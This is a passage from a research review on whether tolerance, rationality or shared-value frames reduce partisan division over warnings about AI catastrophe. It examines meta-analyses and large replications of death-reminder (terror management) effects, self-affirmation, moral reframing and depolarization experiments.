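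The main quantity is the *interaction*, which measures how much the effect of a death reminder depends on the value that people have in mind. On average it was g = 0.34, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.26 to 0.41. Schindler and colleagues calculate the interaction as half the difference between the two effects. For example, if a death reminder made people who were thinking about generosity more generous by 0.34 standard deviations, and made other people less generous by the same amount, the effects would differ by 0.68 but the interaction would be 0.34. The same polarizing effect would therefore be a larger number on the scale used in earlier sections.

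The averages behind the interaction also fit the theory:

| Comparison | Average effect on following the value (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Death reminder, among people with the value in mind | 0.40 | 0.30 to 0.50 |
| Death reminder, among people without it in mind | −0.19 | −0.30 to −0.08 |
| Bringing the value to mind, after a death reminder | 0.48 | 0.32 to 0.64 |
| Bringing the value to mind, with no death reminder | −0.08 | −0.18 to 0.02 |

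The last row shows that, without a death reminder, bringing a value to mind had no detectable effect. On this evidence, a sentence about tolerance might help a leaflet about extinction but do nothing for one about lost jobs. However, Schindler and colleagues think the true effect without a death reminder may be larger than it looks. If journals prefer experiments with a large interaction, they will favor those in which the value happened to have a large effect after a death reminder and a small one without it.

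#### Signs of selective publication

An experiment would need 366 participants to have a 90% chance of detecting an interaction of 0.34. The median experiment had 113, which gives a chance of about 43%. At that rate, about 21 of the 49 published experiments should have found a significant interaction, but 41 did. Either the researchers were extremely lucky or many nonsignificant results went unpublished.

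Several of those results were Schindler's own. He and Marc-André Reinhard had studied the "door-in-the-face" technique, in which someone asks for a large favor, is refused and then asks for a smaller one. The apparent concession brings the norm of returning favors to mind. Their two published experiments found that death reminders made people more responsive to the technique, with interactions of 0.48 and 0.38. Their six unpublished experiments gave interactions of 0.22, 0.05, 0.02, 0.00, −0.11 and −0.24. Together, the eight results make it doubtful that the effect exists, although the two published ones suggest that it is fairly strong.

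The eleven unpublished experiments that Schindler and his co-author Immo Fritsche contributed have a simple average effect of −0.04, and none had a significant effect in the predicted direction. One, with 323 participants, had a significant effect in the opposite direction, with honesty in mind worsening the effect of a death reminder on cheating in a dice game. The twelfth unpublished experiment, from a doctoral dissertation with 384 participants, also had a significant reversed result. These two experiments are among the four largest in the collection. Schindler and colleagues say that reversed findings count against the theory.

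When journals mainly publish significant results, small published experiments usually show larger effects than large ones, because a small experiment needs a larger effect to reach significance. The experiments here show this pattern, which is a sign of publication bias. Schindler and colleagues used four methods to estimate what the interaction would be without selective publication. Two extrapolate from the relation between sample size and effect size to a hypothetical experiment of unlimited size, and the other two use the p-values.

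| Method | All 61 experiments | The 49 published experiments |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.34 (0.26 to 0.41) | 0.43 (0.37 to 0.49) |
| Extrapolation along a straight line | −0.36 (−0.71 to 0.00) | −0.07 (−0.26 to 0.12) |
| Extrapolation along a curve | −0.03 (−0.23 to 0.17) | 0.16 (0.04 to 0.28) |
| Method based only on significant p-values | 0.15 (0.01 to 0.27) | 0.15 (0.01 to 0.27) |
| Method based on all p-values | 0.05 (−0.06 to 0.16) | 0.18 (0.06 to 0.30) |

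Every correction lowers the estimate, but by different amounts. The figure of −0.36 probably doesn't mean that values backfire after a death reminder. Straight-line extrapolation tends to overshoot, and here a few small experiments with very large effects tilt the line. Extrapolation also goes wrong if small experiments have larger effects for a reason other than bias. For example, they more often take place in a laboratory, where an experimenter can make the thought of death more vivid than a web page can. Schindler and colleagues checked this explanation by looking only at laboratory experiments, and the smaller ones still found larger effects.

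When researchers study a real effect with adequate samples, very small p-values (below 0.01) are more common than values just below the significance threshold of 0.05. Among the 41 significant results, 54% of the p-values were between 0.03 and 0.05, as one would expect if researchers had tried several analyses and reported the one that gave a significant result. However, the 16 p-values below 0.025 were concentrated near zero, which suggests that some of the experiments detected a real effect.

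The results also do not depend much on which experiments count as about "norms". When Schindler and colleagues used a stricter definition (30 experiments), the uncorrected interaction was again 0.34, and the corrections brought it to between −0.38 and 0.04. With a looser definition (89 experiments), it was 0.38 before correction and between −0.10 and 0.24 after.

The interaction seems to be small or absent, probably between zero and 0.2. The experiments don't refute it, because researchers would need about 1,900 participants for a 90% chance of detecting a true value of 0.15, and the largest of the 61 experiments had 396. Only two of the 61 were preregistered.

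#### Conditions under which the effect was larger

The average interaction was 0.42 when researchers mentioned the value openly or got people to think about it consciously, and 0.20 when they used subtle hints. This difference disappeared when Schindler and colleagues left out the unpublished experiments, most of which had used subtle hints, so it is only weak support for stating a leaflet's appeal to tolerance outright. The average was 0.21 in online experiments and 0.40 in laboratory experiments, and a difference remained among the published experiments alone. The online figure is more relevant to AI warnings because most people will see them on a screen.

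The evidence on timing fits the theory less well. Worldview defense should begin only after a delay, so most researchers insert an unrelated task between the reminder of death and the measurement. The ten effect sizes from experiments without such a task averaged 0.39, compared with 0.31 for those with one task and 0.34 for those with two. The differences were not significant. If the interaction is real, it may not arise in the way the dual-process model describes.

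All these comparisons were exploratory, and the team ran many of them, so some would look interesting by chance.

### The five experiments on tolerance

The overall average mixes tolerance with values that have little to do with AI warnings, such as returning favors. Most of the unpublished experiments concerned honesty and reciprocity, and none concerned tolerance, so a defender of tolerance frames could fairly object that the worst results come from other values. Five of the 61 experiments compared a tolerance prime with a neutral one:

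| What participants judged | Participants | Interaction (g) | Standard error | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to have contact with Muslims | 149 | −0.07 | 0.20 | 13% |
| An author's rights | 243 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 16% |
| A critic of the United States (1992) | 50 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 8% |
| Anti-Islamic statements, in a laboratory | 79 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 10% |
| Anti-Islamic statements, online | 396 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 53% |

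Schindler and colleagues did not pool these five separately, but their published figures are enough for a rough calculation. The standard method, *inverse-variance weighting*, gives more weight to more precise experiments. Each result counts in proportion to 1 divided by its squared standard error, which is why the last experiment contributes more than the other four together:

pooled g = Σ(g/SE²) / Σ(1/SE²) = 47.6 / 189.6 ≈ 0.25

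standard error = 1/√Σ(1/SE²) = 1/√189.6 ≈ 0.07

The 95% confidence interval is therefore about 0.11 to 0.39. Taken at face value, that is decent evidence that thinking about tolerance changes how people respond to death reminders. The interaction is half the difference between two effects, so 0.25 means that the effect of a death reminder differs by half a standard deviation between people who have tolerance in mind and people who don't. For example, on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, thinking about death might raise hostility by about 12 points among people who saw neutral material and not change it among people who had just thought about tolerance.

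The calculation doesn't correct for publication bias, and five experiments are too few to do so reliably. It also assumes that all five experiments estimate a single true effect, which is doubtful when the outcomes range from an author's rights to contact with Muslims. For some experiments in the collection, Schindler and colleagues used only the people or conditions for which the original researchers had predicted an effect. The standard errors suggest that this happened here. An interaction estimated from all 243 participants in the experiment on an author's rights should have a standard error of about 0.13, but the actual figure is 0.18, which corresponds to about half as many people. An average over subgroups in which researchers predicted an effect will tend to be higher than an average over everybody.

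*The Influence of Existential Threat and Tolerance Salience on Anti-Islamic Attitudes* (Vail and Courtney, 2019) reports the two experiments on anti-Islamic statements. The American participants read a congressman's hostile remarks about Keith Ellison, a Muslim member of the House of Representatives. Thinking about death made participants agree more with the remarks if they had been given neutral material, but it did not make those reminded of tolerance less accepting of Ellison's beliefs and practices. Vail and Courtney reported the same results in the laboratory and in the larger, preregistered online study. Schindler and colleagues, however, calculated that the interaction between death and tolerance reminders narrowly missed statistical significance in both.

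The online study probably gives the best single estimate, because its size and preregistration made chance results and selective analysis less likely than in the other experiments. Its estimate of 0.19 has an interval from just below zero to about 0.39, so a modest benefit from tolerance is plausible, though there may be none. Vail and Courtney also found that death reminders did not change participants' political orientation, which is some evidence against the idea that any threat pushes everybody to the right.

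### Hostility to people and belief in a risk

In all five tolerance experiments, participants judged a person, a group or somebody's rights, not whether a danger was real. Across the wider collection of 61 experiments, researchers measured outcomes such as charitable giving, cheating, support for military force and the appeal of a suntan, but never belief in a large-scale risk. The evidence therefore bears most directly on affective polarization and on how people treat the messenger. A Republican who reads a tolerance-framed warning might think better of the campaigner who wrote it and still consider the idea of an AI catastrophe absurd.

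Two experiments conducted during the COVID-19 pandemic are more relevant to threats that affect everyone. Researchers primed either individualism or collectivism, with or without a reminder of death, and asked participants about their intentions to protect their health or to get vaccinated. The interaction between the primed value and the death reminder was 0.23 for health protection and 0.31 for vaccination, and only the vaccination result was significant. The results suggest that a value can influence what people plan to do about a danger after thinking of death. However, the value was collectivism, not tolerance or rational thinking, and the participants already knew that the virus existed, while many readers of an AI warning would doubt the danger itself.

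Extinction warnings also differ from the standard experiment, in which people write about dying and then judge something unrelated, such as an essay about America. In a warning, the reminder of death is the claim that readers have to judge, so they can get rid of the frightening thought at once by deciding that the claim is false. Tolerance gives them no particular reason to resist doing that. Analytical thinking might give them one if the evidence is good, but Simon and colleagues did not test this.

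The experiments may also have used weak versions of the values. The theory requires that participants regard the value as important in their own culture, but none of the researchers checked whether they did. Schindler and colleagues suggest telling people what members of their own group believe, for example that 82% of students share a norm of generosity. For an AI warning, the equivalent would be a true statement that most people in the reader's party think opponents deserve a fair hearing. This frame could be stronger than any used in the tolerance experiments. It could also provoke reactance, and readers who do not identify with the party would have little reason to care.

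## Replications of the death-reminder effect

A tolerance or rationality frame can reduce worldview defense only if death reminders cause it. For years the evidence that they do looked overwhelming. In 2010 Burke, Martens and Faucher combined 277 experiments and found an average correlation of r = 0.35 between being reminded of death and defending one's worldview or self-esteem. In standard deviations, the unit of Hedges' g, that is

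d = 2r/√(1 − r²) = 0.70/0.94 ≈ 0.75

or about 19 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25. Few effects in social psychology are that large.

In *Are we truly special and unique?*, Rodríguez-Ferreiro, Barberia and colleagues (2019) found signs of publication bias in the same 277 results, where Burke and his co-authors had seen none. Less precise experiments had larger effects, and results that only just reached statistical significance were the most common. A model that allows for selective publication lowered the average effect to r = 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.30), or d of about 0.45 (0.28 to 0.63).

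Even an effect of 0.45 would be hard to detect in experiments of the usual size. Sætrevik and Sjåstad (2022), in *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures*, calculate that their sample of 784 had over 17 times as many people per group as a typical experiment in this field. A typical group therefore had about 23 people, which gives roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of 0.45. With a chance that low, a literature made up mostly of successes probably leaves out many failures. No statistical correction can recover the missing results with any certainty, so researchers began to repeat the experiments with more people.

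### Many Labs 4

The largest replication attempt was Many Labs 4, in which 21 American laboratories repeated a 1994 experiment by Greenberg and four colleagues. Half the participants, chosen at random, wrote about their own death, and the other half wrote about watching television. Everyone then rated the writers of two essays, one praising the United States and one criticizing it. The researchers measured worldview defense by how much participants preferred the writer who praised the country.

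Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff (2019) designed *Many Labs 4* to test whether expert advice affects the result of a replication, rather than to study the death-reminder effect itself. When a replication fails, people often say that the new researchers lacked the skill to run the experiment properly. So the project randomly assigned about half of the labs to design their own version from the published article, without expert advice. The other labs followed a procedure that the team had worked out with several of the original authors, which included informal tips. If the advice mattered, these labs should have found a larger effect.

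Neither group found a death-reminder effect. In *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues report that the overall result in the final 2022 publication was g = 0.07 (confidence interval −0.03 to 0.17), from more than 2,000 people in 21 labs. That publication's main analysis used only 17 labs and about 1,550 people, because the team left out the smallest labs and any data collected before the preregistration. Even the top of the interval is well below 0.28, the bottom of the bias-corrected range from the older experiments.

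The project could not show whether expert advice helps. There may be no effect for the advice to bring out, or the effect may exist but the original researchers could not explain what it takes to produce it. Klein and his co-authors could have distinguished these possibilities only if at least one group of labs had succeeded.

At least one original author had objected to the timing. The labs collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, around the election of Donald Trump, when students may have read an essay about America differently than usual. Klein and colleagues accept that death reminders might cause worldview defense only in certain political climates. If so, the theory would still be of little help in writing AI warnings, since a tense election season is when a campaigner would worry about dividing people.

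#### The dispute over exclusions

Chatard, Hirschberger and Pyszczynski, the last of whom helped create the theory, raised a more technical objection. They argued that the preregistered plan required at least 40 people in each condition at each lab, and that Klein's team had broken it by including labs with fewer. When they analyzed only the labs that met this requirement, they found a significant effect. Researchers also disagreed about which participants to include. The original researchers had advised that the effect might appear only among white, American-born participants, or only among those who also identified strongly with America, because an attack on America does not threaten everybody's worldview.

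Hoogeveen and her co-authors reanalyzed the data under each side's rules, and then under their own. They used the *Bayes factor*, the likelihood ratio from Kahan's example, to measure how many times more probable the data are if death reminders have no effect than if they have the same positive effect in every lab. A value of 10 is strong evidence for no effect, and a value near 1 is no evidence either way.

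| Whose rules | Participants included | People | Labs | Effect in standard deviations (95% interval) | Bayes factor for no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klein's team | Everyone | 1,544 | 17 | 0.02 (−0.12 to 0.16) | 5.4 |
| Chatard's team | Everyone | 699 | 7 | 0.08 (−0.12 to 0.28) | 2.2 |
| Chatard's team | White and American-born | 378 | 7 | 0.14 (−0.11 to 0.39) | 0.95 |
| Chatard's team | Also strongly American in identity | 225 | 7 | 0.18 (−0.12 to 0.49) | 0.79 |
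| Hoogeveen's team | Everyone | 2,211 | 21 | 0.01 (−0.11 to 0.12) | 10.3 |
| Hoogeveen's team | White, American-born, strongly American in identity | 272 | 9 | 0.05 (−0.22 to 0.32) | 2.8 |

The estimates rise as Chatard's rules get stricter, as the theory's defenders would expect. But the strictest version keeps only a tenth of the participants, and its interval includes both zero and 0.45, so it can't support the theory or count against it. Hoogeveen and colleagues then tried all 45 distinct combinations of the exclusion rules. In 43 of them the evidence favored no effect, sometimes only weakly. The other two favored an effect by factors of 1.5 and 1.7, which is very weak evidence, and each used less than half of the data.

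An early version of this work, *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* (2020), concluded that effects this small make the entire field of death-reminder studies uninformative. The later abstract omits that claim, and rightly, because a single procedure tested on American students cannot settle the question for every kind of death reminder.

### Other countries, other essays and the end of the world

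Using an essay on a subject other than America did not clearly restore the effect. In a 2001 experiment, people who had thought about death gave much higher ratings to an essay arguing that humans are unlike other animals (d = 1.13), but the comparison involved only 20 people. Rodríguez-Ferreiro and his co-authors repeated the experiment with 128 students in Barcelona and found a difference of 0.09, with an interval from −0.26 to 0.44. Reviewers suggested that Spaniards might fear death less than Americans do, or care less about being different from animals. However, the Spanish students rated the essay almost exactly as the original American control group had, so it seems to have meant much the same to both groups. The team registered its plan only after analyzing the data, so this is weaker evidence than a preregistered study.

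Sætrevik and Sjåstad preregistered both of their experiments. The one in Norway, with 101 students, is relevant to tolerance frames because it included a test of democratic values. Participants read two essays on how the country should respond to terrorism. One favored open debate and social integration, and the other favored censorship and surveillance. Most participants strongly preferred the first. If people respond to thoughts of death by holding on to what their culture values, a death reminder should have strengthened that preference. It had no significant effect, though a sample of this size could have missed a moderate one. The experiment didn't prime students with democratic values, so it doesn't test whether a reminder of tolerance would have helped.

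The second experiment, with 784 Americans online, comes closest to a test of polarization. Participants placed themselves on a seven-point scale from very liberal to very conservative after rating the usual essays about America. Those who had written about death were no more patriotic than those who had written about toothache (d = 0.01), and the effect did not depend on their politics (p = 0.97). Conservatives were more patriotic than liberals in both groups. A sample of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations between the effects on liberals and conservatives, so the experiment could have missed a smaller polarizing effect. Sætrevik and Sjåstad also asked people how they would share a lottery prize. In Norway, the death group said they would give more to friends and charities, but the difference was not significant. In the larger American sample,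 the death group said they would give significantly less, so the pattern is probably due to chance.

*Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) reports five American studies. In one of them, 47 people wrote about all human life suddenly coming to an end, which is closer to reading that AI could kill everybody than writing about one's own death is. Another 55 wrote about their own death, 60 about losing all their friends and family, and 41 about dental pain. The researchers found no difference in worldview defense between the people who wrote about the end of humanity, the loss of loved ones and dental pain, so they merged these groups and compared them with the people who wrote about their own death. They found no difference in that comparison either.

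This study is the only evidence here on thoughts of extinction, and it is weak. With 47 people in one group and 41 in the other, it was likely to detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more. One of many exploratory analyses suggested that people who had written about the end of humanity were harsher on a critic of America than people who had written about their own death (p = 0.045). That would fit the idea that extinction is the greater threat, but the result deserves little weight because it is so close to the 0.05 threshold and was one of so many tests.

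Treger and colleagues pooled the ratings of the anti-American essay from all five studies (651 responses) and found an average effect of almost exactly zero. They had not preregistered the studies. However, they had designed them to extend the death-reminder effect rather than check it, and had hoped to find it, which gives the failures some credibility.

### Whether thoughts of death last

None of these failures shows which step of the process went wrong. Participants may not have kept death in mind after the writing task, or they may have kept it in mind and felt no need to defend anything. In *Registered Replication Report*, Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025) tested the first possibility with about 3,400 students in 22 labs across 11 countries. A journal agrees to publish a registered report before anyone knows the results, which removes the usual temptation to report only successes.

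The students wrote about either death or dental pain. Some then went straight to a word task, while others first read a short article about a renovated hotel. In the task, they either completed 25 unfinished words, six of which could become death-related words such as "skull" or "grave", or made five words from a set of letters. Writing about death brought death to mind only slightly. On average, students who wrote about death completed 0.17 more death-related words out of the six than those who wrote about dental pain (interval 0.06 to 0.29), and made 0.06 more from the set of letters.

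Thoughts of death faded after a delay, as most thoughts do, whereas the dual-process model predicts that they come back. Students who read about the hotel before the word task completed an average of 0.2 fewer death-related words than those who went straight to the task.

This is a particular problem for the rationality frame. Simon and colleagues explained its benefit by saying that careful thinkers avoid the later return of death thoughts. If those thoughts don't return, careful thinking has nothing to prevent. A defender could answer that in Simon's experiments the thoughts returned only among people going by their feelings, and that students filling in an online form were already thinking carefully. Treger and colleagues similarly suggest that paid online workers, who have an incentive to be attentive, may think about their own death rationally. If so, a line asking online readers to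 reason carefully would add little, because they would already be doing it.

### What defenders say about weak reminders

Some psychologists think that large replication projects miss real effects because participants are not involved enough. A participant filling out a standard form alone at a screen for course credit may write two sentences about dying without imagining it. A null result then doesn't show how people respond when they do imagine it. On this view, failed replications are also more harmful than false discoveries, because other researchers will keep testing a false discovery but may abandon a true idea that appears to have failed.

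The replications themselves offer some support for this. Rife and colleagues discarded about a quarter of their 4,641 participants, for reasons that included ignoring the instructions and finishing in under five minutes. On the task of forming five words, students in most labs produced less than half a death-related word on average, even straight after writing about their death. If worldview defense requires vivid thoughts of death, this procedure may never have produced them. The pandemic may also have reduced the difference between the groups, because the labs collected their data from spring 2020 onwards, when students who wrote about dental pain probably had death on their minds too. In the Norwegian experiment, a test at the end of the session showed no sign that death-related words were more distracting to students who had written about death than to the others.

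This reply also casts doubt on the earlier experiments, because about 80% of those that Burke and his co-authors collected used the same writing task. If the task is too weak to produce worldview defense in thousands of people, it is hard to see how it produced a large effect in groups of two dozen. The students in Barcelona and Norway also took part in person, which weakens the defense that the earlier experiments worked because an experimenter was there to make people take the task seriously. To restore confidence in the effect, someone would need to run a large preregistered experiment with a stronger reminder, check that the reminder keeps death in participants' minds, and then find worldview defense.

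### Consequences for AI warnings

The replications imply that a tolerance frame would have much less added hostility to prevent. In the illustration based on the five tolerance experiments, a death reminder raised hostility by about 12 points on a 100-point scale among people who did not have tolerance in mind. The Many Labs 4 estimate of 0.07 corresponds to about two points, and the top of its interval to about four. Even if a frame removed all of this added hostility, few campaigners would notice the difference. Tolerance might still make people kinder than usual after a death reminder, instead of only preventing hostility. Many Labs 4 cannot rule this out because it did not prime any values, but the meta-analysis of experiments that did found at most a small effect after correcting for publication bias.

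Writers of warnings also have little reason to avoid mentioning death for fear of setting off worldview defense. Vivid extinction messages may still be a bad idea, because readers may find them hopeless, bossy or hard to believe whether or not terror management theory is right. The replications also did not test whether readers deny the danger itself, which is easier with an AI warning than with the fact that everyone dies. If thoughts of death are strongest at first and fade within minutes, researchers should look for this denial while people are still reading.

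Researchers could test for the effect by warning some people that AI will kill them and others, in equally bleak terms, that AI will take permanent control but leave everyone alive. They would then ask both groups how likely and how distant the danger is, immediately and again after a delay. Detecting an average effect of 0.07 standard deviations with 80% probability would take about 6,400 people, or about 25,600 to detect a difference of that size between the effects on Democrats and Republicans.

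## Experiments on accuracy, self-affirmation and shared values in political disagreement

A tolerance or rationality frame could be useful even if death reminders have no effect, because people argue defensively about politics even when they aren't thinking about death. In separate experiments, researchers have tried to make partisans judge evidence more fairly and to make them dislike each other less.

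### Asking for careful reasoning

The wording of a request to reason carefully seems to matter. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, started from the finding that people on both sides of the death penalty debate think a study is better conducted when its results favor their side. They asked some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible. They asked others to consider at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. The request to consider the opposite reduced bias more than the request to be fair. A parallel experiment on judging a stranger's personality gave the same result. The two experiments had only about 150 participants in total. They measured judgments made on the spot, so they don't show how long the benefit lasts.

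People asked to be fair probably think they already are, whereas asking them to consider the opposite gives them a specific check. A leaflet on AI risk could ask, "If these researchers had used the same methods and concluded that advanced AI was safe, would you trust them?" Some readers who are already worried might realize that they would have dismissed a reassuring study, and become less worried. A good rationality frame could therefore make readers less biased without making them more concerned.

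Paying people for correct answers is another way to encourage accuracy. In two American experiments published in 2015, John Bullock and three colleagues asked factual questions on which the parties tend to disagree, such as how the economy had done under a particular president. Small payments for correct answers reduced the gap between Democrats and Republicans by more than half. When the researchers also paid a smaller amount for answering "don't know", the gap shrank by about 80%. Many partisans apparently know that they don't know the answer, but give the one that favors their party when they aren't paid to be accurate.

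Some of the partisan disagreement in surveys about AI may be cheering for a party too, rather than sincere belief. Researchers would have difficulty measuring how much, because they can't pay people for a correct answer about a catastrophe that may or may not happen, and no one could be paid after correctly predicting extinction. Experiments with payments also don't show how people respond to a leaflet, since its readers aren't paid for being right.

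#### Whether better reasoners are more biased

The main reason to fear that a rationality frame will backfire is Kahan's study of numerical skill and gun laws, which had 1,111 American participants. Some of them had to decide from a table like this one whether a skin cream worked:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share who got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
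| Patients who did not | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Participants did not see the last column. A hasty reader notices that 223 is the largest number and concludes that the cream works, but calculating the shares shows that patients did better without it. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns, where crime had either fallen or risen. The researchers swapped the column headings for half of the participants, so the correct answer sometimes favored gun control and sometimes counted against it.

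Partisans were more likely to give the correct answer when it suited their politics, by about 25 percentage points among those with weak numerical skills and about 45 points among those with strong skills. Kahan and his co-authors call this *motivated numeracy*. On their account, skilled people accept the hasty answer when they like it and do the calculation only when they don't.

Two preregistered studies cast doubt on this account. Emil Persson and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021, and Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand tested the idea in a large representative American sample in 2023. Neither team confirmed that people with better numerical skills are more politically biased. These results make it less likely that asking readers to think carefully will divide them further, but they are not evidence that it will bring them together.

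### Self-affirmation

*Self-affirmation* means recalling a value or skill one is proud of, usually by writing about it. The theory is that people resist unwelcome evidence partly because accepting it would threaten their sense of being good and capable. Someone who has just written about being a loyal friend has another source of self-respect, so she should find it easier to admit that her political side is wrong about something.

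Cohen, Sherman and colleagues (2007), in *Bridging the Partisan Divide*, tested whether this depends on what else people have in mind. In a pilot study, students wrote about living up to an important value or failing to, then read a report arguing that American foreign policy had helped create the conditions for the September 11 attacks. For some students, the experimenter wore an American flag pin and said the study was about current events. For others, she wore a white lab coat and said it was about rational judgment, a technique that Simon and colleagues had used in their 1997 experiments on rational thinking and death.

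The lab coat did not make the students less biased. Patriotic students rated the report lower than unpatriotic ones did, whichever essay they had written. The difference disappeared only among students who had seen the flag pin and written about living up to a value. Three further experiments, two of them about negotiating an abortion law, produced the following averages:

| Participants and outcome | What the researchers emphasized | After self-affirmation | After writing about a personal failing |
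|---|---|---|---|
| 43 patriotic students, openness to the report (1 to 9) | Standing up for one's beliefs | 6.40 | 5.22 |
| | Being rational | 5.70 | 5.96 |
| 35 students who supported abortion rights, concessions made | Their own true beliefs | 7.43 | 3.94 |
| | Nothing | 4.45 | 5.56 |
| 39 students who supported abortion rights, restrictions accepted | Commitment to a cause | 10.23 | 8.05 |
| | Compromise | 7.91 | 11.11 |

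In the first of these experiments, students who had been thinking about rationality were no more open to the report overall than those who had been thinking about their convictions (averages of 5.83 and 5.81). This is evidence against rationality frames, but it doesn't show that they are useless, because the experiment had no control group of students who had been thinking about neither. Cohen and colleagues warn that telling people to be rational may even be counterproductive if the arguments that follow are weak. They did not test this, because every student read the same well-argued report.

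The last experiment is the most relevant to tolerance frames. Students in the compromise group read that the best negotiators can see the other side's point of view. Among students who had written about hurting or disappointing someone, this group accepted about three more restrictions than the group told to stand up for its beliefs, but among students who had affirmed themselves, it accepted about two fewer. Cohen and colleagues explain that self-affirmation frees people from whichever identity the situation brings to mind, including that of a cooperative person. If so, praising readers' character in a leaflet before asking them to be tolerant could make the request less effective.

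However, each group had only about ten students, so none of these averages is precise. The benefit of self-affirmation may also be smaller than it looks. The comparison group wrote about a personal failing rather than a neutral topic, and some of the difference could come from that essay making students more stubborn.

Lyons, Farhart and colleagues, in *Self-Affirmation and Identity-Driven Political Behavior*, list this paper among seven that report promising results for self-affirmation in politics. Another of the seven, by Binning, Sherman and colleagues (2010), tested whether self-affirmation would make Democrats more favorable to John McCain and Republicans more favorable to Barack Obama during the 2008 election. But Lyons and colleagues also bring together new studies by separate research teams, which used different versions of the exercise and consistently found little effect on policy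 attitudes, factual beliefs, conspiracy beliefs or dislike of the other party. These findings deserve more weight than the early successes because they cover many designs and do not depend on a journal's preference for positive results.

Even a reliable effect would be hard to use. The students in the experiment on the foreign policy report spent 10 to 15 minutes alone in a room writing about their values, and few people who pick up a leaflet about AI will do that.

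### Appealing to the audience's own values

*Moral reframing* means defending a position with values the audience already holds. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer developed the technique after noticing that partisans usually argue from their own side's values. Environmental campaigners, for example, tend to talk about harm and care, which matter especially to liberals. In an experiment they published in 2013, some participants instead read a message about keeping the environment pure and uncontaminated. Conservatives tend to value purity more than liberals do, and those who read this message expressed about as much concern for the environment as liberals did. In later experiments, conservatives became more supportive of same-sex marriage when the argument described gay couples as proud and patriotic Americans, and liberals became more supportive of military spending when the argument was about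 fairness and opportunity for the poor.

These experiments measured opinions rather than feelings about the other party, so they are more relevant to a gap in concern about AI than most research on partisan hostility. A warning for conservatives might say that Americans have a duty to defend self-government and family life against machines that nobody controls. However, participants answered right after reading, so the experiments do not show how long the change lasts.

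Moral reframing also gives readers a new reason to care, so it changes a warning's content as well as its framing. An appeal to conservative values will narrow the gap in concern about AI only if conservatives start out less concerned. If they are already as worried as liberals, the same message could open a gap. A campaign that sends each side a different message may also look insincere to anyone who sees both.

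### Reducing hostility between the parties

The largest study of partisan hostility is a *megastudy*, an experiment that tests many treatments on the same population with the same outcome measures. In *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues (2024) asked researchers and campaign groups for ways to improve relations between Democrats and Republicans. With the help of an expert panel, they chose 25 of the 252 suggestions and randomly assigned 32,059 American partisans to one of these treatments or to a control group. They measured animosity by asking how warmly people felt about the other party's supporters and how much of 50 cents they would give one of those supporters.

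On a scale from 0 to 100, animosity averaged 68.1 in the control group. The treatments reduced it by 5.0 points on average, and 23 of the 25 had a significant effect. The results of those closest to an appeal for tolerance or shared values were as follows:

| Treatment | Change in animosity |
|---|---|
| Video of people with opposing views getting along | −10.5 |
| Article saying that most Americans are tired of political conflict | −10.2 |
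| Article about Democrats' and Republicans' shared American identity | −9.2 |
| Text explaining that everyone has the same basic moral concerns | −5.1 |
| Quiz showing how far the parties' policy views overlap | −3.4 |

The most effective treatment, a beer commercial, reduced animosity by about half a standard deviation. *Political polarization threatens fairness and reciprocity in the USA* notes that viewers are never told it is a commercial. In the video, which lasts nearly four and a half minutes, pairs of strangers build a piece of furniture together before learning that they disagree strongly about an issue such as climate change or feminism. They are offered the chance to leave, but all of them stay to talk over a beer.

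None of the 25 treatments was a line asking for tolerance. The closest to the fair-hearing leaflet was probably a message from a supporter of the other party who wanted to understand opposing views. It reduced animosity by between 5 and 9 points, but participants also saw that person's survey answers and wrote a reply, so it was much more engaging than a sentence at the end of a warning. Information about policy agreement had smaller effects than stories about likeable people or reminders of a shared identity. A campaigner who wants to reduce hostility might therefore do better to show a Republican and a Democrat working together on AI safety than to print a chart showing that they agree.

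#### Why the effects are small and short

Voelkel and colleagues surveyed 8,644 of the participants again about two weeks later. They retested ten of the successful treatments, including the seven strongest, and found that six still reduced animosity significantly. On average, 32% of the original effect remained. If the beer commercial's effect had shrunk by the average proportion, it would have fallen from 10.5 points to about 3.4.

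*Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025), by Derek Holliday, Yphtach Lelkes and Sean Westwood, is more pessimistic. It combines 77 treatments from 25 published studies and finds an average improvement of 5.4 points on a 101-point scale. According to Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (2025), three quarters of that improvement, or about 4 points, disappeared within a week and almost all of it within two.

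The two teams found nearly the same initial effect but compared it with different periods. Voelkel and colleagues say a five-point reduction reverses about eight years of rising hostility, based on the average increase between 1978 and 2016. Westwood and colleagues compare the reduction with the seven-point increase between the 2016 and 2020 elections alone. Both comparisons make the treatments look more effective than they are, because the rise in hostility has lasted and most of the reduction has not.

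Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood tested combined treatments on 3,500 people and repeated treatments on more than 5,000. Neither approach produced substantially larger or longer-lasting reductions. Campaigners should therefore not assume that adding a rationality frame to a tolerance frame, or sending the same leaflet every month, will have a cumulative effect.

Westwood blames the fading on political and media systems that reward outrage, since people return to them as soon as the experiment ends. The sociologist Turgut Keskintürk (2025), in *Experiments Can't Reduce Partisan Animosity*, thinks that a short treatment changes only what people have in mind when they answer, not their long-standing attitudes. The two explanations are compatible, and both fit how quickly the effects fade. But Keskintürk goes too far in claiming that experiments cannot change people's dispositions. Coppock's newspaper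 articles still affected readers' opinions a month later. Readers of a tolerance-framed AI warning may therefore remember its argument about AI for longer than they feel kindly towards the other party.

### Conversations across party lines

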